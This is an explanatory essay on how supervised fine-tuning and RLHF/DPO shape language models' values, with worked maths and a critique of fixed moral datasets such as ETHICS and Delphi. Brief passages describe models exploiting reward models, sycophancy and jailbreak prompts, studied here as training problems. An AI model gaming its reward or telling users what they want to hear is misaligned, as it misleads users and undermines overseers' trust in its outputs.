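# Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as ways to give language models values

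## How models are trained on examples and on comparisons

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that generate text. People often ask chatbots questions that have no purely factual answer, such as whether a country should admit fewer immigrants or whether to tell a friend a painful truth. A model's answers to such questions express values, and developers shape those values mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train it to produce answers that people prefer. Researchers disagree about how well either method gives a model values. Some think that no fixed collection of human judgements can do so. Others trust human comparisons or a small set of carefully chosen examples, while some critics argue that both methods only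 preserve what some group of people thought at the time.

A value here is a standard that a model's answers express when a question calls for a judgement and not only for facts. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" as a question that calls for a judgement, and "What is the current immigration rate?" as one that does not. This definition concerns only outputs. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) also frames the problem in terms of behaviour, because having moral values might require beliefs, desires or self-awareness that language models plausibly lack. A social norm, by contrast, is a group's shared expectation about how to behave, which can change with time and place. An answer that declines to take sides on immigration may follow a norm about how professionals talk to strangers without expressing a position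 on immigration.

### The pretrained model

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text. They adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in a passage. The result, called a base model, continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France. Instead of answering, it may continue with similar questions about Germany and then Italy.

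The people who wrote the training text disagree with one another, and pretraining does not resolve their disagreements. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), with enough representative data, the model's probabilities approach the actual distribution of what people write in a given context. How the model continues a sentence about immigration therefore depends heavily on the preceding text. It is likely to produce one sort of opinion after the masthead of a restrictionist newspaper and another after the letterhead of a refugee charity. Pretraining is meant to do this, but it makes the model a poor adviser. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers.

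Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a base model to an author who can write many characters. On their account, it makes sense to talk about a character's values, but it is much more doubtful whether it makes sense to talk about the underlying model's values. Later training, called post-training, refines one character, the Assistant. Marks and his co-authors are unsure how complete this account is. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual post-training methods: supervised fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from reward models, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave.

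Base models have no settled values, but they aren't blank slates. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the worry that if post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many writers, its values come from whatever those fragments contain. Base models also give lopsided answers when asked directly. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared base models from three families with their instruction-tuned versions, which have been through post-training. On political questions, the base models gave neutral answers 0 to 5.1% of the time, and the tuned ones 11.4 to 22.1%. Lopsided answers don't always reflect opinions, though. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of OLMo, an open model, answered "no" all 1,222 times it was asked a political survey question. That looks like a habit of completing questionnaires, so it is weak evidence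 of political views.

### Supervised fine-tuning

For SFT, developers collect prompts and pair each with an answer they would like to see. Such an answer is a demonstration. They wrap each pair in a fixed format, with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and then train the model with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. As Lambert explains, they normally leave the prompt out of the calculation, so that the model learns to produce answers and not users' questions. For a prompt *x* with example answer *y*, the quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is the negative log-probability of the answer:

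$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to the answer *y* after the prompt *x*. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so the loss is a sum with one term per token.

Take the immigration question as the prompt and suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the model only ever gives one of two answers. Answer A sets out the main arguments on both sides. Answer B says that immigration should continue and argues for it. The model starts out giving A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. If A is the demonstration, the loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. Training adjusts the parameters to bring that down. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and it reaches zero only when the model always answers A. (Real answers are far less probable than this. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each already make a probability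 of about 0.00003.)

B doesn't appear in the formula, so it loses probability only because A gains some, and the model gets no indication of whether B was a terrible answer or nearly as good. The loss also doesn't separate what the answer says about immigration from its punctuation, since each token contributes its own term. If the dataset holds ten demonstrations for this prompt, seven of A and three of B, the average loss is lowest when the model gives A with probability 0.7. SFT therefore reproduces the mix of positions in its examples, even if nobody chose that mix on purpose.

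### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF normally starts from a model that has been through SFT, because a model that continues the prompt instead of answering it produces little that people can usefully judge. Developers sample two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. The record of the two answers and the person's choice is called a comparison, or preference pair. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people in 75 countries. When asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". The person preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. A comparison on the immigration question has the same form. It records that the annotator picked A, but not whether they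 did so for its even-handedness, its prose or its length.

To turn verdicts into something a model can train on, developers assume that each answer has a hidden score *r*, its reward, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one to the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

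If A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, the probability that an annotator prefers A is 0.73. Rewards of 11 and 10 give the same probability. Only differences in reward can be learned from comparisons, as Liu and colleagues stress, so the rewards can show which answer is better but not whether either is acceptable. The basic formula also gives each answer a single score for all annotators. A probability of 0.73 could mean that all annotators lean mildly towards A, or that 73 in a hundred firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B, and the reward gap is the same in both cases.

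People cannot score the millions of answers that a model produces in training, so developers train a second model to predict their judgments. This reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Its loss on a comparison is −log sigmoid(*r* of the preferred answer − *r* of the rejected one). With the rewards above, the loss is 0.31 if A won the comparison and 1.31 if B won. Over many comparisons, the rewards settle at values where the predicted share of wins matches the actual share.

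Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model generates fresh answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the parameters a little towards the answers that scored well. Left to itself this process goes wrong, because the reward model is only accurate for answers like those it was trained on, and a model free to wander will find nonsense that happens to score highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from a reference model, usually the SFT model they began with:

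$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and a larger β penalizes that movement more heavily.

Suppose SFT happened to leave the immigration question untouched, so that the reference model still gives A with probability 0.2, and set β at 1. A model that stays where it is earns an average reward of 0.2 and pays no penalty. One that always answers A earns 1 but pays 1.61, for a total of −0.61. The best total, about 0.30, lies in between, with A at a probability of 0.40. This follows from a general result, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point of their own method. The penalised objective has an exact optimum, in which an answer's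 probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β):

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

For the two answers this gives 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and 0.54 is 40% of the total.

The formula has two consequences for values. First, a small β exaggerates the annotators' preferences. At β = 0.25, the same modest reward gap raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.93, although only 73% of people preferred it. Second, the result depends heavily on the reference model. At β = 1, an answer that starts at a probability of 0.001 needs a reward advantage of 6.2 to become as likely as one that starts at 0.5, which means being preferred in 99.8% of comparisons between them. An answer that the reference model never gives stays at zero whatever its reward. Actual training only approximates the optimum,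 but the objective itself favors answers that the reference model already makes likely.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same optimum without a reward model. They turn the formula around, so that the reward of an answer becomes β times the logarithm of how much more probable the model has made it than the reference model did. Putting this into Bradley-Terry gives a loss that developers can compute directly on stored comparisons:

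$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start, the model and the reference model agree, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. When A has risen to 0.40, the bracket equals 1 and the loss is 0.31. If 73% of the stored verdicts favour A, the average loss is lowest at this point, which is also the target of RLHF. With real answers, the two methods can give different results. Widening the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer is enough to lower the DPO loss, and Lambert notes that in practice both often become less probable, the rejected one faster, while probability shifts to answers that appear in neither column of the data.

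### Signal, source and objective

SFT and RLHF each combine three choices that developers can make separately. Arguments about the two methods often treat each as a single unit, so people can easily mistake a result about one choice for a result about another.

The signal is the kind of judgement in the data. A demonstration presents one answer as the thing to say, while a comparison ranks two answers and so also contains information about what to avoid. Training on any kind of comparison, including RLHF and DPO, is called preference training.

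Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just produced, and off-policy when the answers come from people, other models or earlier versions of the same model. The term "human demonstrations" can mislead, because models may have written many of the examples. The SFT data for Tülu 3, an open model, consists of about a million examples that Lambert describes as primarily synthetic, many of them written by GPT-4o and a large Llama model. Comparisons can also consist of answers from other models. For Olmo 3, a later open model, the developers took the preferred answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion.

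The objective is the quantity the optimiser is set to increase, either the likelihood of given answers or the reward for the model's own answers. The training signal does not determine which objective is used. In rejection sampling, a common technique, developers have the model write several answers to each prompt, keep the one that the reward model scores highest, and then run ordinary SFT to increase the likelihood of that answer.

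| Method | Signal | Source of the answers | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on collected answers | Demonstrations | People or other models (off-policy) | Likelihood |
| Rejection sampling | Comparisons, through a reward model | The model itself, a batch at a time | Likelihood of the best-scoring answers |
| DPO on stored comparisons | Comparisons | Earlier or other models (off-policy) | Penalised reward, by way of a likelihood |
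| RLHF | Comparisons, through a reward model | The model itself (on-policy) | Penalised reward |

Liu and colleagues call SFT "inherently static" because a model trained on a fixed set of demonstrations does not adapt to new preferences without retraining. The same is true of DPO in its usual form, which trains on human comparisons collected once and not updated. In RLHF, the model generates new answers at every step, so arguments for training on fresh answers support RLHF but not the usual form of DPO. The objection to fixed data still partly applies to RLHF, because the reward model that scores the answers usually learned from comparisons gathered beforehand and does not change until someone collects more.

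Despite the name RLHF, the reward in much current reinforcement learning comes from an AI grader. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the price of a strong model's verdict at less than a cent. The grader may use a principle from a constitution to pick the better of two answers, or it may mark an answer against a rubric, a checklist that another model has written for that prompt. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers can do without a judge. No program can check an answer to the immigration question, so a person or a model has to judge it. Liu and colleagues describe the AI verdict as a proxy for the human one, with biases that affect everything trained on it. Lambert says human data is noisier than synthetic data but much less biased, and that companies still regard human data as a major advantage.

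### How researchers measure a model's values

Nobody can read values off a model's parameters in the way the definition above requires, so researchers ask the model questions and classify its answers. In one approach, Bhatia and colleagues measured a model's stance on open questions. They started with 8,100 prompts from PRISM, filtered out the purely factual ones, and kept 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. The model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral, and the researchers averaged these estimates over all the answers on a topic. A model's value on immigration is therefore three numbers, such as 0.3 support, 0.6 neutral and 0.1 oppose. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. Repeating the test at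 several points during training shows value drift, the change in a model's positions over that time.

Dilemmas require a model to make a choice that it could avoid in an open question. The researcher describes a situation in which two values conflict, such as honesty and kindness, and records which one the model's choice favours. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) also varies the perspective, framing and pressure in each scenario to test whether the preference holds. A third method uses opinion surveys to measure how closely a model's answers match those of the public or of some group within it. Unlike the other two methods, surveys allow a comparison with people. However, a fixed set of options can produce a clear numerical result even when the model has no underlying view, as OLMo's 1,222 noes show.

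Different methods of measuring a model's values can give conflicting results, and even a single method can give inconsistent ones. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) used everyday dilemmas and survey questions, varied the length of the answers, and found that models expressed inconsistent values across different uses. Post-training does not reliably fix this. *Whose Side Are You On?* tested how consistently models hold a political stance across several prompts and found that instruction tuning raised agreement from 56.9% to 61.7% for one Llama model but lowered it from 60.8% to 49.5% for a Gemma model. Many of the disagreements involved neutral answers rather than directly opposed stances, and excluding neutral and unsure answers raised agreement for the tuned Llama model to 73.9%. An experiment that counts neutral answers as a position can therefore make a model's values appear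 to have changed when the model has only become less willing to take a stance.

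## The case against fixed sets of moral judgements

One way to give a model values is to collect people's judgements of right and wrong and train the model to reproduce them. Several research groups tried this in 2020 and 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. Critics think it cannot work with a fixed annotated dataset, which is a set of human labels, demonstrations or comparisons collected once and not updated. They accept that a model can learn to predict the labels, often very well. But they think a model that predicts how certain people once judged certain cases has not acquired a standard it can apply to other cases, for other people or at a later date.

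### How researchers built the datasets

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote most of the examples. For the commonsense part, a worker described one act that was clearly wrong and another that was not. Five other workers then labelled each scenario, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. The researchers took longer scenarios from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong, keeping those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. The data came from English speakers in the US, Canada and Britain. The researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital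 punishment.

Hendrycks and colleagues then fine-tuned several language models to predict the labels. One of them, RoBERTa-large, scored 90.4% on the commonsense part, where guessing scores 50%. It scored 63.4% on a harder test made up of examples that two smaller models tended to get wrong. Across all five parts, the best model averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test and 47.9% on the harder one. Some of the errors were absurd. Trained to score how pleasant a situation is, RoBERTa-large rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. The fine-tuned models were tiny by current standards, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe ETHICS as large enough to test what a pretrained model understands about ethics, but too small to teach a model ethics.

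Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected everyday norms for *Social Chemistry 101*. They showed workers 104,000 one-line situations, taken from Reddit, an advice column and a collection of short stories, and asked which unspoken rules each one brought to mind. The workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". They also labelled rules on twelve attributes, including how bad the action is, whether it is legal and how many people would agree. Only 137 workers took part, writing an average of more than 2,000 rules each; 89% of them were white and 94% had lived in the US for ten years or more. Models trained on the dataset wrote relevant rules for new situations, and human raters gave the best model 2.78 on a scale from 1 to 3. The models were much worse at estimating how many people would agree with a judgement. When GPT-2 XL labelled the actions it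 had generated, it scored only 0.36 out of 1 on this attribute, compared with 0.82 on legality.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, combined Social Chemistry, part of ETHICS and some smaller datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgements. They used it to train Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter model that returns a verdict on any situation a user describes. Delphi rates helping a friend as good, for example, but helping a friend spread fake news as bad. It gave the right verdict on 92.8% of unseen examples from the Norm Bank, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a much larger model that had not been trained on it. The public sent Delphi more than four million queries, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that its answers showed pervasive biases and inconsistencies. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version of the work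 in 2025.

The figure of 1.7 million overstates how many separate judgements people made. About 87% of the entries come from Social Chemistry, and Jiang and colleagues increased their number by rewording them. The same action can appear as a statement and as a question, with or without its background, and a rule of thumb can appear both as the worker wrote it and with its judgement reversed. Most of what they call a "moral textbook" therefore comes from the same 137 workers.

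Researchers still build datasets of this kind. *JETHICS* (2025) covers the categories of ETHICS in Japanese, with about 78,000 examples. In *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, Zeng and Mai (2026) merged ETHICS, Social Chemistry and the newer, multilingual UniMoral into 421,662 samples. The three sources used different moral categories, so Zeng and Mai trained models to fill in the missing labels. One of these models, which chose a point on a five-point scale, was exactly right 54% of the time and almost always within one point. They then mixed the samples into ordinary SFT data for a small Qwen model and tested whether its choices of action matched the values it endorsed. The score was 0.849 with no moral data, 0.852 with 10% moral data, and 0.838 with 70%. They ran each mixture only once, so differences this small could easily be noise. A model trained on their dataset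 in 2026 can still be learning verdicts that people gave in 2020.

### What a label leaves out

Everyday situations vary in too many ways for any dataset to cover them. Twenty details that can each be present or absent allow more than a million combinations, and a single detail can reverse a verdict. Delphi judges that killing a bear is wrong, that doing so to save a child is OK, and that doing so to please a child is wrong. Jiang and colleagues offer such cases as evidence that the model generalises beyond its examples, which seems fair, since nobody could have labelled every reason for killing a bear. However, Delphi's test examples came from the same pool as its training examples, so the 92.8% measures how well it handles situations that the same workers might have written. It is much less informative about situations that none of them had in mind. For example, an AI agent that finds signs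 of fraud in its user's email has to decide whether to tell anyone, which people writing about weddings and noisy neighbours in 2020 had little reason to consider.

Many moral questions also have several acceptable answers. In one situation from Social Chemistry, someone wants to withdraw a wedding invitation from a friend who has been insulting the marriage. One rule of thumb is that people paying for a celebration can invite whomever they want, and another is that it's tacky to uninvite a guest. Both are reasonable, and a good adviser would mention both. But *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reports that many situations in the dataset have few rules, and that most of these situations have rules supporting only one side. The researchers created rules for the other side by replacing the judgement words with their opposites.

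ETHICS is more one-sided because Hendrycks and colleagues discarded scenarios on which annotators disagreed. This made the labels more reliable, but it left the training data without any questions where the best response is that reasonable people differ. The researchers also tested whether their models' confidence could separate about 1,000 contested scenarios from clear-cut ones. The best model scored 69% on a measure where chance is 50%. Demonstrations have a similar problem, because training on one answer to the wedding question makes other good answers less likely.

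The SFT loss contains only the example answer, so a demonstration also doesn't train the model to avoid a cruel answer more than a clumsy one. Moral labels are better here because they mark bad acts as well as good ones. But the commonsense part of ETHICS has only two labels, so kicking a dog and killing a person are both labelled wrong. One of the fine-tuned models was 99.7% confident that kicking a dog was wrong, but that figure measures the model's certainty, not how serious the act is. Social Chemistry instead has a five-level scale, from very bad to very good.

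The well-being part of ETHICS had to capture degrees, so Hendrycks and colleagues used comparisons. Workers ranked situations by how pleasant they were, and the researchers trained the model on these rankings with the same loss that developers use for reward models. The model learned a scale, but it ranked the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a car accident. Comparisons can in principle convey how bad something is, but a weak model may still learn them badly.

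Lastly, the labels omit the reason for the verdict, so a model can learn to associate the verdict with superficial features of the wording. Hendrycks and colleagues gave BERT-base, another of their small models, a scenario in which the narrator advises a woman to be sterilised to improve the gene pool. The model assigned a probability of 37% to this being clearly wrong, and 63% when the narrator commanded her instead. Advising and commanding differ morally, but the probability also changed with the woman's name, which is morally irrelevant. It was 55% when she was called Lauren and 46% when she was called Ruth.

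Stronger models presumably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But high accuracy doesn't prove that a model has learned the right reason, because a model that has learned a pattern in the wording that fits every labelled case would score just as well. The reason and the pattern give different verdicts only in new cases. Some of Delphi's verdicts on new cases are encouraging. It labelled mowing the lawn late at night rude, but acceptable in the middle of nowhere, as one would expect if it had connected the rule with noise and neighbours. Some researchers now include reasons in the training data, which gives the model more information than verdicts alone.

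### How labels go out of date

Every label comes from particular people at a particular time. Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers label each of 400 rules. Women, city dwellers and people in Democratic-leaning states tended to expect wider agreement with the judgements, although the differences were small. Human feedback on chatbot answers has similar problems. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined part of a well-known Anthropic dataset of comparisons. Where their annotators disagreed, the most common causes were different thresholds for what counts as bad (37%), different criteria (29%) and the subjectivity of the question (28%). They also list drift over time as a problem with human feedback.

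Opinion on some moral questions has reversed within a generation. In surveys by the polling company Gallup, the share of Americans who said gay or lesbian relations were morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 48% in 2008, 52% in 2010 and 71% in 2022, then fell to 64% in 2023. Gallup also found that support for legal marijuana rose from 12% in 1969 to 31% in 2000, 50% in 2011 and 68% in 2020.

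If Forbes and colleagues had collected their rules in 2001, a rule that called it wrong for two men to date would have matched majority opinion, but it would have been outdated by 2010. Their actual dataset includes the rule "You shouldn't smoke weed", which probably would have had majority support in 2000. By 2020 two-thirds of Americans wanted marijuana to be legal, so the rule may already have been a minority view when the worker wrote it, although people can support legalisation and still disapprove of smoking. Labels for legality can become outdated overnight. A label marking marijuana smoking as illegal in New Jersey would have been correct in 2020 but wrong from February 2021, when the state legalised it.

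ETHICS probably contains few outdated labels, because the researchers avoided divisive topics and filtered for agreement. Some divisive questions can still pass the filter. If the population is evenly split on a question, five random annotators will divide at least four to one 37.5% of the time, and the label is then random. But ETHICS mostly avoids outdated labels by leaving out questions on which opinion is changing. A model trained on it gets no guidance on those questions, which are often the ones where guidance would be most useful.

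Majority labels also hide gradual change. If support for a practice rises from 20% to 45%, the label stays "wrong", but a further rise of only ten points changes it to "acceptable". On gay relations, a majority label would have changed once, around 2009, and missed both the rise in support before that and the larger rise afterwards. This problem comes from taking a majority and not from SFT, which would reproduce the split in opinion if the data included every vote. Social Chemistry partly records that split, since workers estimated what share of people would agree with each judgement. However, they had only five broad bands to choose from and were guessing at other people's opinions.

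Errors in a fixed set of labels could build up as moral judgements change. If 2% of the labels that are still right go out of date each year, the share still right after *n* years is 0.98ⁿ, so 9.6% are wrong after five years and 18.3% after ten. An ordinary test score would not reveal this, because the test labels are as old as the training labels. A model that matches 92.8% of its test labels, as Delphi did, would still score 92.8% on that test after five years, but it would match only about 85% of current judgements. For simplicity, this estimate assumes that there are only two possible verdicts and that the model's errors are unrelated to the ageing of the labels.

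The result depends heavily on the 2% rate, which is only an assumption. At 0.2% a year, 1% of the labels would be wrong after five years. The errors would also not be spread evenly. Suppose nine-tenths of the labels concern stable norms and never go out of date. The rest concern changing norms, and each year a fifth of those that are still correct go out of date. After five years, only 6.7% of the whole dataset would be wrong, but that would include two-thirds of the labels on changing norms. A model trained on labels with a low overall error rate could therefore still be badly out of date on the questions where opinion has changed.

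### Outdated guidelines and weaker models

Training data can also become outdated for reasons unrelated to public opinion. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of staleness. Specification staleness occurs when a developer changes its guidelines for the model but keeps the old examples. Suppose a developer once wanted its model to decline questions about immigration policy and now wants it to set out the main arguments on both sides. The old examples of declining now train the model to break the current guidelines. Capability staleness occurs when an older, weaker model wrote the example answers, and training a better model on them can make it worse.

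Irpan and colleagues compared fresh and stale answers in two experiments. The first concerned sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good judgement. They asked multiple-choice questions and added that the user favoured a wrong answer. In the fresh condition, they trained each model to give the answer it had given when the user expressed no opinion. In the stale condition, they used answers to the same questions that GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model, had written for an earlier study. All five models did worse on general knowledge when trained on the stale answers. Four also became worse at resisting the user's suggestion than with fresh answers, while the smallest resisted about equally well in both conditions.

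The second experiment concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests. Here the stale answers came from models just one generation older, and training on them sometimes worked worse than training on fresh answers and sometimes better. On one test, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more harmless requests after learning from Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers than after learning from its own. Irpan and colleagues suggest that a single generation may be too small a gap to make stale answers much worse for training.

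These results are better evidence about capability than about values. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers reflected both older guidelines and a weaker model, so the first experiment cannot separate the two effects. For specification staleness, Irpan and colleagues argue mainly from the method's design that when a model generates its own training answers, those answers automatically reflect the guidelines it currently follows. That helps only if someone has already taught the model the new guidelines, and how to do so as norms change is a separate problem.

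Researchers appear to have published few direct tests of whether models' moral judgements lag behind current opinion. One could ask a model the questions from a long-running survey and see which year's results its answers match best. But even if a model released in 2026 matched public opinion in 2015, the cause might be its pretraining text, which covers many decades, rather than old labels. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one base model, each on labels that people gave to the same questions in a different year, and compare the results. Zeng and Mai varied the amount of moral data but not its age, and they measured whether the model acted consistently with its stated values, not whether those values were current. For now, the claim that fixed labels make models lag rests mostly on evidence that opinion changes and on the reasonable assumption that models learn what their labels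 contain.

### Delphi's critics and the replies

Talat and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, raised an objection to Delphi that would apply even if norms never changed. Delphi learns from pairs of situations and judgements, so it learns *p*(*j* | *s*), the probability of a judgement *j* given a situation *s*. If it learned this perfectly, its judgements would have about the same distribution as answers from a poll of the people who supplied the data. Talat and colleagues argue that one cannot reasonably expect more. In their view, Delphi can mimic a population, but it does not learn the general sense of ethics that its name, a reference to the ancient oracle, suggests.

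Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi was meant only to predict how people judge, not to establish how they should. They compare it to a procedure the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a theorist collects many people's judgements of particular cases and looks for the principles behind them. They also think scientists should not choose moral principles for everyone else, so they consider learning from many ordinary people more legitimate than writing rules.

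This is a better defence of Delphi as an experiment than of a chatbot trained in the same way. A user who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague usually wants advice, and a prediction of what 137 American workers would have said is an odd substitute. The method also does not keep the researchers' values out. Jiang and colleagues included a dataset of social biases to make Delphi less racist and sexist, which was sensible but was also a moral judgement about which of the crowd's views to correct. They accept that a model built only on crowd judgements will pick up the crowd's shared prejudices, and they favour combining such judgements with general principles of justice, as Rawls later recommended. So they agree with Talat and colleagues that labels are not enough, and disagree mainly about how useful the labels are as a starting point.

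Defenders of fixed data can also point out that many core norms change slowly. People have long disapproved of theft, betrayal and pointless cruelty, and probably will continue to. When Hendrycks and colleagues asked ten workers in India to relabel each short scenario in the commonsense test, the majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms and other misunderstandings. This evidence is indirect because it compares people in different places rather than at different times, and it covers only scenarios that the researchers had selected for agreement. Still, it suggests that labels for clear-cut cases carry over well to people with a quite different background.

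When norms change, people can relabel the data, and they needn't redo all of it to find out whether there is a problem. If 9.6% of the labels in a large dataset were out of date, asking new annotators about a random thousand would normally give an estimate within two percentage points of that figure. Researchers could then concentrate on topics where the new answers differ most from the old ones, or where the original annotators expected disagreement. This is a good answer to the worry that judgements go out of date, although somebody has to keep updating the dataset and retraining the model. It does much less to answer the other objections. New annotators can correct the verdict on smoking marijuana, but they will not supply a missing reason or a second acceptable answer unless asked, and they will only see situations already in the dataset.

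## The case for learning from human comparisons

Picking the better of two answers is less work than writing a good one, and advocates of comparisons think it also teaches a model more. They have strong evidence that training on comparisons makes models more helpful, but much less evidence about its effect on models' values, because the best-known experiments hardly dealt with values.

### What comparisons add

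People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Many who could not write a careful reply to someone deciding whether to move a parent with dementia into a care home could still tell which of two replies was kinder or had overlooked something important. Liu and colleagues add that qualities such as politeness and harmlessness are hard to capture in a single correct answer. According to *Why do we need RLHF?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, RLHF began as a way for non-experts to set goals for an AI system when the best behaviour is hard to demonstrate, so it aims to outperform demonstrations.

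Comparisons also include bad answers, which demonstrations leave out. If annotators keep rejecting answers with invented facts, preference training specifically makes such answers less likely. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a model can improve even from pairs in which the preferred answer is weak, as long as the rejected one is weaker. If this holds for values, annotators wouldn't need an ideal reply to the immigration question, only pairs in which one reply is fairer than the other.

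RLHF also trains the model on its own mistakes. During SFT, the model predicts each token after text that someone else wrote. In use, it continues its own text, and an early mistake can lead to text unlike any demonstration. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Why do we need RLHF?* cites a classic result about learning by imitation. If a learner makes an error with probability ε at each step, its total error over *T* steps can grow as *T*²ε in the worst case, but only as *T*ε if it gets corrections in the situations its own behaviour leads to. Ignoring constants, a 1% error rate over an answer of 100 tokens would give 100 errors in the first case and one in the second. Language models rarely go wrong so badly, perhaps because they can partly correct themselves. But a model might still open its answer on immigration by insulting the person who asked. No demonstration starts that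 way, so SFT offers no example of how to continue. In RLHF, the reward model can give the whole answer a low score, and training then makes the opening rarer.

Finally, a reward model can score answers that nobody has judged. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained one on summaries of Reddit posts and then tested it on summaries of news articles. It agreed with human labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. But when labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. And when the researchers optimised very hard against an earlier reward model,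 its scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. These results don't show whether a reward model can judge unfamiliar moral situations as well as unfamiliar news stories.

### The founding experiments

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an early attempt that went wrong. Researchers used 60,000 human labels to train a model with 774 million parameters to summarise text. They had asked the labellers only to ensure accuracy, and the labellers preferred sentences copied straight from the original, so the model learned to copy.

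Stiennon and colleagues tried again a year later and worked much more closely with their labellers, giving them training, detailed instructions and regular feedback. They started from about 123,000 Reddit posts and used the summary each poster had written as a demonstration for their SFT models. Then they collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries for RLHF. Labellers preferred the summaries of the RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times larger. For an RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 65% even after the researchers adjusted for its longer summaries. Length accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over SFT.

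The SFT models were at a disadvantage, however, because they learned from whatever Reddit users had written, while the labellers spent thousands of hours on comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have required as much labelling time for high-quality demonstrations, which they could not afford. Their experiment therefore shows that careful comparisons beat demonstrations of mixed quality, but not whether they beat careful demonstrations.

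The experiment also has little to do with values. About two-thirds of the posts concerned relationships, and many must have described moral conflicts, but labellers judged how faithfully a summary conveyed the post, not whether the poster had behaved well. They would therefore have rated an accurate summary of a callous post highly.

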